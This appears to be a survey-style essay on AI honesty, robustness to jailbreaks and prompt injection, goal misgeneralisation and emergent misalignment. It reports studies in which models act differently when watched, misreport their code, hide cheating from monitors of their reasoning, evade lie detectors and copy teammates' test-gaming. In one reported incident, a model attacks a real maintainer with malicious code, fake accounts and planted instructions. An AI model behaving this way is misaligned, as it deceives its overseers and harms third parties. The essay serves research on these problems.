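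Newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a short, tentative experiment that added one line to a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while the rates for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made some cheating look like a mistake by the graders.

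Honesty would also have limits even if no system could fake it. An honest system can withhold information, which Evans and colleagues' standard deliberately allows. Overseers also have to think of the right question. Evans and colleagues suggest follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would consider an earlier answer misleading. An honest saboteur would have to admit that its report about the tests was misleading or refuse to answer, but only if someone asked.

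An honest system may still not know the answer. Models predicted their own conduct poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's study, so a model might honestly say that it would never break a rule and then break one. It might also believe that some harmful action is good and honestly deny intending any harm. In both cases, the honest answer reflects a flaw in the system's self-model or values.

Finally, people may be unable to tell what a system believes. A very capable system might represent the world using concepts that human language has no words for, so any short answer would leave out something important. Overseers then couldn't check its statements against its beliefs, and training for honesty could reward whatever sounds sincere.

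### Training models to be honest

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tried two simple ways of reducing lies. The first was an extra developer instruction to answer honestly and truthfully, which raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Llama 2 13B. If these are percentage points, the 7B model went from lying in 21.5% of examples to lying in about 9%.

The second changed the model's internal activations. The researchers ran the model on the same text with an honest framing and a dishonest one, and took the difference between the resulting activations. They then trained a small set of extra weights to push the model's normal activations in the honest direction:

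target = activations on the text + α × (activations with honest framing − activations with dishonest framing)

where α sets the strength of the push. This raised the score by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger one.

Both methods reduced lying without teaching the models any facts, which supports the idea that honesty is a separate propensity. But the models were small and old, and the score also rises when a model becomes more evasive. Because the conflict came from a prompt, the experiment also doesn't show how the methods would affect a system with its own reasons to lie.

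In Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), researchers trained models to lie or keep secrets in various ways, then compared methods of getting the truth out of them. Simple methods did well, especially training on general examples of honest behaviour, but none came close to eliminating the lies. Because the researchers had created the dishonesty, they knew what the models were hiding and could check whether a method had uncovered it. Dishonesty that developed by accident, or that a capable model had reason to protect, might be harder to remove.

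Training can also use a lie detector to encourage honesty when human raters can't spot the lies. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Their detector looked for signs of deception in the model's activations, and its warnings helped determine which answers training rewarded. Some models became honest and others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended on how accurate the detector was, how freely the model could try different answers and how strongly training kept it close to its original behaviour.

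A small calculation shows why exploration matters. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1 point more than an honest answer and a detected lie earns 1 point less. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, lying changes the model's average reward by

(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

If a detector catches 95% of lies, a lie loses 0.9 points on average. But if it catches only 20% of one unusual kind of lie, that kind gains 0.6 points on average. A model that tries many kinds of answer will probably find this kind of lie, and training will then reinforce it. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, training on a fixed set of example answers, which prevents this search, produced honesty more reliably.

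The danger is greater if the model is a goal-directed saboteur, because it might deliberately look for the detector's blind spots. A developer who trains against a detector also loses it as an independent check, because if the detector stops finding lies, either the model has stopped lying or it has learned to hide its lies.

Google found a similar problem in a model's written reasoning, which developers often monitor for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while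 features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior was getting worse and harder to detect.

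In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google gives this episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Omission alone was enough to produce this result, so a benchmark limited to false statements would have missed it.

OpenAI has tried to reverse this incentive by rewarding disclosure. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), it asked a model to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions and where it had cut corners. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and the report could not lower the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated could gain more reward by admitting it. The model often confessed to misconduct that its answer had concealed. Many of its failures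 to confess seemed to occur because it had not recognised that it had done anything wrong.

Confessions expose misconduct without preventing it, so under the intervention test they change what a system discloses more than they change the rest of its behaviour. Disclosure would still be very valuable in a misaligned system. But separating the two rewards removes the disincentive to confess only for a model that cares about reward. The billing saboteur wants its flaw to stay in the software, and a confession would lead the company to fix it. Developers could also restore the disincentive for ordinary models by using confessions to decide which answers to penalise.

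## Robustness to unusual and hostile inputs

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or designed to make it fail. For example, a lie detector that misses one unusual kind of lie stops being useful once a model learns to lie in that way. Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least three abilities, which differ in what is supposed to stay the same when the inputs change.

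### Accuracy, tasks and restrictions

Suppose the billing assistant receives invoices in a layout that wasn't in its training data. If it still reads the amounts correctly, it is robust to distribution shift because its accuracy stays the same.

A supplier might hide text in an invoice instructing the assistant to pay a different bank account. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the system should read but not obey. A robust assistant carries on with the task its user gave it.

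A caller might also pretend to be an auditor and ask for customers' card numbers, which the assistant isn't allowed to give out. A robust assistant keeps to this restriction however the caller phrases the request. An input that gets a model to break such a restriction is called a jailbreak.

One kind of robustness doesn't guarantee the others. An assistant that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, but it would be useless for billing. An assistant that could read any layout would also be better at reading a sentence hidden in the document.

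### Disturbances that nobody intended

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) measures how agents cope with ordinary flaws in the information they are given. It uses 25 tasks from a benchmark of professional work, such as banking and law, and 25 from a benchmark of tool use in everyday software. Each task has 12 altered versions, made by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making information wrong. The change can be in the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the descriptions of the agent's tools. Every task remains solvable, though sometimes the agent has to ask for the missing information.

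With the alterations, ten current models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on an index of general capability, yet on the professional tasks Pro lost 4.4% and Flash lost 46.6%. Flash had the best score of all ten models on the unaltered versions, so a company that looked only at those would have picked the model that lost the most. There were only 25 unaltered tasks, so luck may have exaggerated the drop. A model's loss on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of its loss on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% on the professional tasks but 28.1% on the software tasks.

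Xu and colleagues read 30 of Flash's failures and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. They also found that rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. A false description causes no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to check it. The assistant that mistook a live database table for an old copy had the same problem. Preventing mistakes like these depends mostly on competence.

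### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Hostile inputs are harder to classify. In their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues found that some tests of resistance to attack follow general capability closely and others don't:

| Test | What the model faces | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reading questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% |
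| AdvGLUE++ | Language questions altered by stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Gradient attacks on images | Tiny changes calculated to cause an error | −41.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Manipulative prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Model-written jailbreaks | Prompts that a language model refined by trial and error | −42.8% |
| Gradient jailbreaks | Text calculated to make a model comply | −28.4% |

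For the image tests, capability means accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A negative correlation means that more capable models were less robust.

The tests at the top of the table use fixed sets of questions. The questions in ANLI were hostile to earlier models because people kept the ones those models got wrong. A newer model has different weaknesses, so for it the questions are only difficult, and it does well on them if it reads well. Even in 2024, the alterations in AdvGLUE made little difference to the correlation with capability, which was similar (61.7%) for the original, unaltered questions.

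An adaptive attacker switches to new inputs when old ones stop working. Suppose a model fails on one input in 1,000. It will score about 99.9% on a fixed test, but an attacker who tries 1,000 different inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. If a better model fails on only one input in 10,000, its test score rises only to about 99.99%, and an attacker who tries 10,000 inputs has the same 63% chance. Real attackers need fewer attempts because they learn from failed ones.

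This explains the image results fairly well, because the gradient attack searches for changes that fool the particular model under attack. But all 63 classifiers in that comparison had been trained to resist such attacks. This training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which may partly explain the negative correlation.

The use of fixed tests doesn't explain the jailbreak results, because Ren and colleagues also prepared their jailbreaks in advance instead of optimising new ones against each model. A likelier explanation is that jailbreaks test whether a model obeys a restriction, while ANLI tests whether its answers are right. A similar difference between conduct and knowledge separated MACHIAVELLI from ETHICS.

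The newer audit by Wang and colleagues included 50 forbidden requests, each presented in three published jailbreak formats. Resistance correlated with capability at +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and at +0.34 (95% interval +0.03 to +0.60) across 41 models, including newer ones. The difference could be due to chance. Even a real rise might show only that developers had trained newer models against well-known formats. An attacker who adapted to each model could get quite different results. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for more than half of the variation in the models' ranks, a larger share than for blackmail and leaks.

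### Does a larger model resist better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of the models performed a simple task, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it, so that ordinary errors wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

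Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When one family of models judged film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, making the model more than 50 times larger made it easier to fool.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. The developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the right answers, retrains the model and repeats. Five rounds cut the success rate of attacks on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They were also better at resisting a slightly different version of the attack, but no model reliably resisted a version very different from the one in training.

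Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues found that, for any one model, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. If, for example, the computation an attacker needs grows with the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses 100 times as much forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. But attacks also required more computation as the models grew, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage with very large models if that trend continued.

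*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared how much computation different kinds of jailbreak need. A gradient attack needed about 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. For an attack that uses ready-made formats and takes little computation, the increase was only 2.8-fold. Much of the 20-fold increase is probably due to the extra computation in each attempt, since a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run.

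Their results for Tulu 3, an open model released at several stages of training, are more worrying. The low-effort attack worked on every forbidden request before the model had learned to act as an assistant. Training on example answers cut its success rate to 50%, but the rate rose to 67% after training on preferences and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training that makes a model more useful can therefore weaken its restrictions.

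### Does more thinking help?

A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite planted text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

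The exceptions fit the idea that more capability can also make a model easier to manipulate. With very little thinking, a model sometimes resisted an attack because it couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. A bit more thinking made the attack succeed more often, and it took much more thinking to make the attack fail.

Thinking did little against attackers who reworded harmful requests. An attacker could usually find a version that wasn't clearly against the rules, and a model can't settle by reasoning whether to allow a request when its rules don't make that clear. Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of thinking, about 16 at each of the three levels in between, and 22.6 at the highest.

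Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in 12 open models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Another model refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of its reasoning budget.

They also found that long reasoning can be a weakness if attackers can see it. A model may write out a secret in a reminder not to reveal it. If every token carried a 0.01% risk of such a slip, the total risk would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, when slips in the reasoning were counted, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning from users helps, but an agent that uses tools while it reasons could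 still act on a planted instruction before it answers.

The benefit of extra thinking also seems to depend on the model understanding its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra thinking only reduced the success rate of altered images against a version of o1 from 46% to 39%. In their own experiments, thinking helped much more after they trained a model's image-processing component to resist such changes. Given an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the trained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The model without this training mentioned it four times, concluded it wasn't there and gave the wrong answer.

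### Superhuman Go programs

If skill alone made programs robust, we would expect to see it in the board game Go. The best programs play far better than any human, each turn allows only a limited number of moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent trying to beat them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary could run a fixed copy of KataGo's network without limit, but it learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by steering the game into a position where KataGo doesn't detect that a large ring of its own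 stones is about to be captured.

More search didn't fix this weakness. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the same trick against KataGo and other leading programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, after which the original adversary never won. Further training of the adversary, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, raised its win rate from 0% to 92%.
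- The researchers also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a new one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's training computation. It did worse when the program searched more deeply.
- They built a program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. It lost to the same kind of attack.

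Most of the successful adversaries used variations on the same ring, which a human amateur can easily learn to handle. The defended programs seem to have learned particular positions but not the general idea.

One of the intuitive arguments that Ren and colleagues distrust is that a superintelligent system would never fall for simple adversarial tricks. These results are good evidence against that claim, but they don't show that every capable system would fall for them. A program that has only played Go might have blind spots that a system with broader training would avoid, and many real attackers can't practise against a fixed copy of their target.

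### Prompt injection in agents

Language model agents have broader training, but they also read material from strangers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In one scenario, a planted message told an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and keep the agent's reply from revealing that anything was wrong.

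Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate matters because attackers can keep trying. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and Gemini in all 37. However, they could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers usually can't.

The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was only −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

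In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link in October. They planted instructions in files, program output and other places an agent would come across during 40 long computing tasks. Across 19 models, the attacks' success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on a general knowledge test. These rates aren't comparable with the contest's, which include every failed experiment by a contestant. Adding protective instructions to the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable cases, though it made some models less useful.

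*CAVEAT* (2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. It tests whether shopping agents still make the best purchase when the shop tries to steer them towards something else. Three versions of GPT-5 never made the best purchase. GPT-5.6-Sol made it 51.7% of the time at its lowest level of reasoning and 90.0% at a high level. Resistance to steering rose with capability here, perhaps because the agent could work out the right answer by comparing products. But the models still did worse with steering than without it on the same choices.

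Developers can train agents to resist planted instructions rather than wait for greater capability to solve the problem. *RAISED* (2026) describes one training method, which improved resistance in a test on a Qwen model while general capability stayed close to its original level. This is nearly an intervention test, but the conflict was between the user and an outsider, so it can't show whether such training would make a misaligned agent behave better.

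### Robustness in a system with bad goals

Robustness probably wouldn't make a misaligned system safer, because it preserves whatever behaviour the system already has. If the billing saboteur copes well with distribution shift, its sabotage will keep working when the company changes its software. If it also resists planted messages, neither outsiders nor the company can use them to redirect it. It would ignore a fake note from investigators saying that the reviewers are away, as well as any attempt to talk it out of its plan. Both kinds of robustness therefore fail the goal-swap test, since they make a misaligned system more effective and harder to redirect.

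A robust restriction offers more protection. If the saboteur has a firm rule against exporting customer data and follows it whatever its other goals, the rule limits the damage the saboteur can do. But jailbreak tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests from other people, and the saboteur can plant its flaw without being asked.

Operators also need to be able to correct a robust system. The assistant should ignore an instruction in a supplier's invoice but follow the same instruction from its operator, so it must both identify the source of an instruction and respond differently depending on the source. Training that only made it resist instructions would also make it resist its operator's corrections.

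The case for robustness is much stronger for the systems that oversee the saboteur. Suppose a second model reviews the saboteur's code. The saboteur could add a comment telling the reviewer to approve the change, which is a prompt injection. If the reviewer obeys, the company has no effective oversight, however good the reviewer is at finding flaws in code written in good faith.

Reward models face the same pressure during training. Ren and colleagues include the argument that a network that scores an agent's actions has to withstand an agent trying to maximise the score. Suppose a reward model judges 999 of 1,000 answers correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is bad. It is 99.9% accurate on a random sample, yet a system that picks the top-scoring answer from the 1,000 will pick the bad one. Training searches through far more answers than that, so it works as an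 adaptive attack even if nobody intends one.

Refusals also need to be robust. Even in a well-aligned model, a rule against helping to make weapons does little good if anyone can get around it with a published jailbreak.

This reply doesn't change the verdict on a robust saboteur, but it shows that the goal-swap test can miss much of a property's value because it evaluates one system at a time. A company would like its reviewer to be hard to manipulate and its saboteur to be easy to manipulate, but it can't easily have both if the two are copies of the same model.

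## Skills that generalise when goals do not

The billing saboteur had bad goals from the start. A system can also behave well throughout training and then pursue a different goal when conditions change, with its skills intact.

### Two kinds of robustness

Suppose a company trains an assistant to settle billing complaints. During training, a complaint closes only when the customer confirms that the problem is fixed, so closing complaints and fixing problems always go together. Then the company installs software that lets the assistant close complaints by itself. The result depends on what the assistant learned to aim for and on whether it can use the new software:

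| | Aims to fix problems | Aims to close complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Can use the new software | Fixes problems | Closes complaints without fixing anything |
| Can't use the new software | Tries to fix problems and fails | Tries to close complaints and fails |

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed dividing robustness into these two dimensions, which he called capabilities and alignment. He thought competent pursuit of the wrong goal was generally more dangerous than breaking down, because a capable enough system might hinder attempts to shut it off. More robustness is therefore not always better. For example, an assistant that couldn't find the right button would do less damage than one that closed 10,000 complaints overnight.

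Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately. A commenter suggested inferring the goal that a system seems to pursue in new conditions, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to pursue that goal equally well. If the fresh system needs a lot of training, the first system has kept much of its skill.

Other readers of *2-D Robustness* disputed whether skills and goals can be separated at all. A robot that plans poorly may take a strange route to its destination. An observer who assumed that it plans perfectly would conclude that it wanted to take that route, and would mistake a failure of skill for a different goal. One commenter replied that people usually have evidence beyond the behaviour itself. They can check, for example, whether a different prompt or a little more training fixes the problem. Such checks don't settle every case,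 but engineers use them in practice to distinguish the two.

### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a system keeping its skills while losing its goal. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

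In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It seemed to have learned to go right, which earned the same reward as going for the coin in every training level and was probably easier to learn.

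Here the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. By contrast, developers whose reward model favours long answers have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin from further experience in the changed levels, with no information about reward there.

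A little variation in training doesn't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide, although location was unreliable. It relied on location less only once the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the agent had no way to learn which from its training.

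A third experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. But the agent learned to pursue keys for their own sake. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

Calling any of this a "goal" takes some interpretation. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, τ. One says that the system is pursuing some reward, and the other says that it is a mere device following a fixed policy with no aim. A system misgeneralises its goal if it scores badly in the new conditions and, on average,

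p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device)

The result depends on how plausible each goal and each device seemed beforehand, so an observer's assumptions still matter, as Kosoy argued. In the CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that predicted future reward.

### The world corrects mistakes but not goals

Training on CoinRun discouraged errors of skill but not errors of aim. Running into an enemy ended the level whatever the agent's goal was. But an agent whose only goal was to go right still reached the coin, because the coin was always at the right end of the level.

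Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, think this asymmetry is general. If a billing assistant misunderstands tax law, the tax office will reject its returns. That is a setback for almost any goal, so almost any system that learns from experience will correct the error. But if the assistant's goal is to close complaints, experience will only teach it better ways to close them. People have to correct the goal, and they can do so only if they notice the problem. Tax law also has roughly one correct account, while a great many goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that when a system becomes much more capable, its skills will carry over to new conditions but its good goals may not. Soares worries that this could happen abruptly, in a system that had looked aligned until then.

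Langosco and colleagues' account of what causes goal misgeneralisation gives the argument some support. They name two prerequisites. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must match the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Both are common. Work on robust skills can therefore help create the conditions for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal, because varying the enemies and obstacles doesn't teach it whether the coin matters.

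People who expect AI to develop gradually, as Christiano does, reply that a system that changes in small steps rarely faces completely new conditions all at once. When the assistant begins closing complaints without fixing anything, customers will complain again, and the developer can add those cases to the next round of training. The 2% result suggests that a few such cases can help a lot. Language models also learn a lot about what people want before anyone trains them to act, so the intended goal may not be much harder for them to learn than a proxy.

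However, retraining only corrects behaviour that somebody recognises as bad. A customer will notice an unsolved problem but perhaps not a subtly misleading explanation of why it can't be solved. A system that can tell when it is being evaluated may also behave well only then, and retraining would reward it for doing so. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether overseers will keep finding errors in a system's goals before its skills make those errors dangerous. Regular retraining could correct its goals as its skills grow if they do, but if capability jumps sharply between rounds of training, the first serious error might come too late to correct.

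### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change what a model is inclined to do without teaching it much. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

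Two comparisons help to explain this effect. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The second result shows that practice at writing flawed code wasn't enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write them.

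*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although they still cheated.

These experiments come close to an intervention test in reverse, because the training changed the models' behaviour far more than their abilities. But the 20% figure is weak evidence of a stable new goal, because it comes from questions the researchers selected, and even on those the model usually gave an acceptable answer.

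### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's conduct can change without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents were told not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

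Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid compared several models with and without one accepted cheat in the record:

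| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than its rate alone, probably because of one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told lone agents this, 30 of 68 cheated with nothing in the record to copy.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

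A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, so the effect could partly reflect ability rather than willingness. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the same cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In both cases the agents had the same code to learn from, so the label must have affected their willingness to use it. But most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

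Agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. They may have concluded that the operators didn't really mind, which would make them more like Christiano's apple-buyer than like the saboteur. That reading is generous, because their instructions explicitly stated the rule. Even when an honest teammate repeated the rule in a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if the record had no labels.

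It isn't clear how long the change lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where nothing carried a label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Yet on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So exposure, unlike fine-tuning, seems to change behaviour mainly while agents can still see the example.

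In real incidents, it is harder to tell whether agents led each other to misbehave or were already misbehaving when they came together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. An agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving.

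### An attack the model said would be harmful

In a July 2026 cybersecurity challenge, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. The test also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general release models.

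AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

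Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas", so it might have honestly believed they weren't real. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran replays with another program simulating the internet. They started from the model's summary of its work, made just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

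When about four facts about the harm were added, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm real people. But with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut this to three out of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect on the model's behaviour, whereas the facts had changed only its answers about the attack.

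Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The answers may not show what the model believed while it was working. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each step, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Its arguments were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers have such files. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its world was fake.

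Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the clearly invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped with the task, true or not, though they have only indirect evidence. That would resemble the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described. A model could then sincerely report harmless intentions during an attack, which would make the attack harder for overseers to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

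To see how common such attacks are, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
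| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
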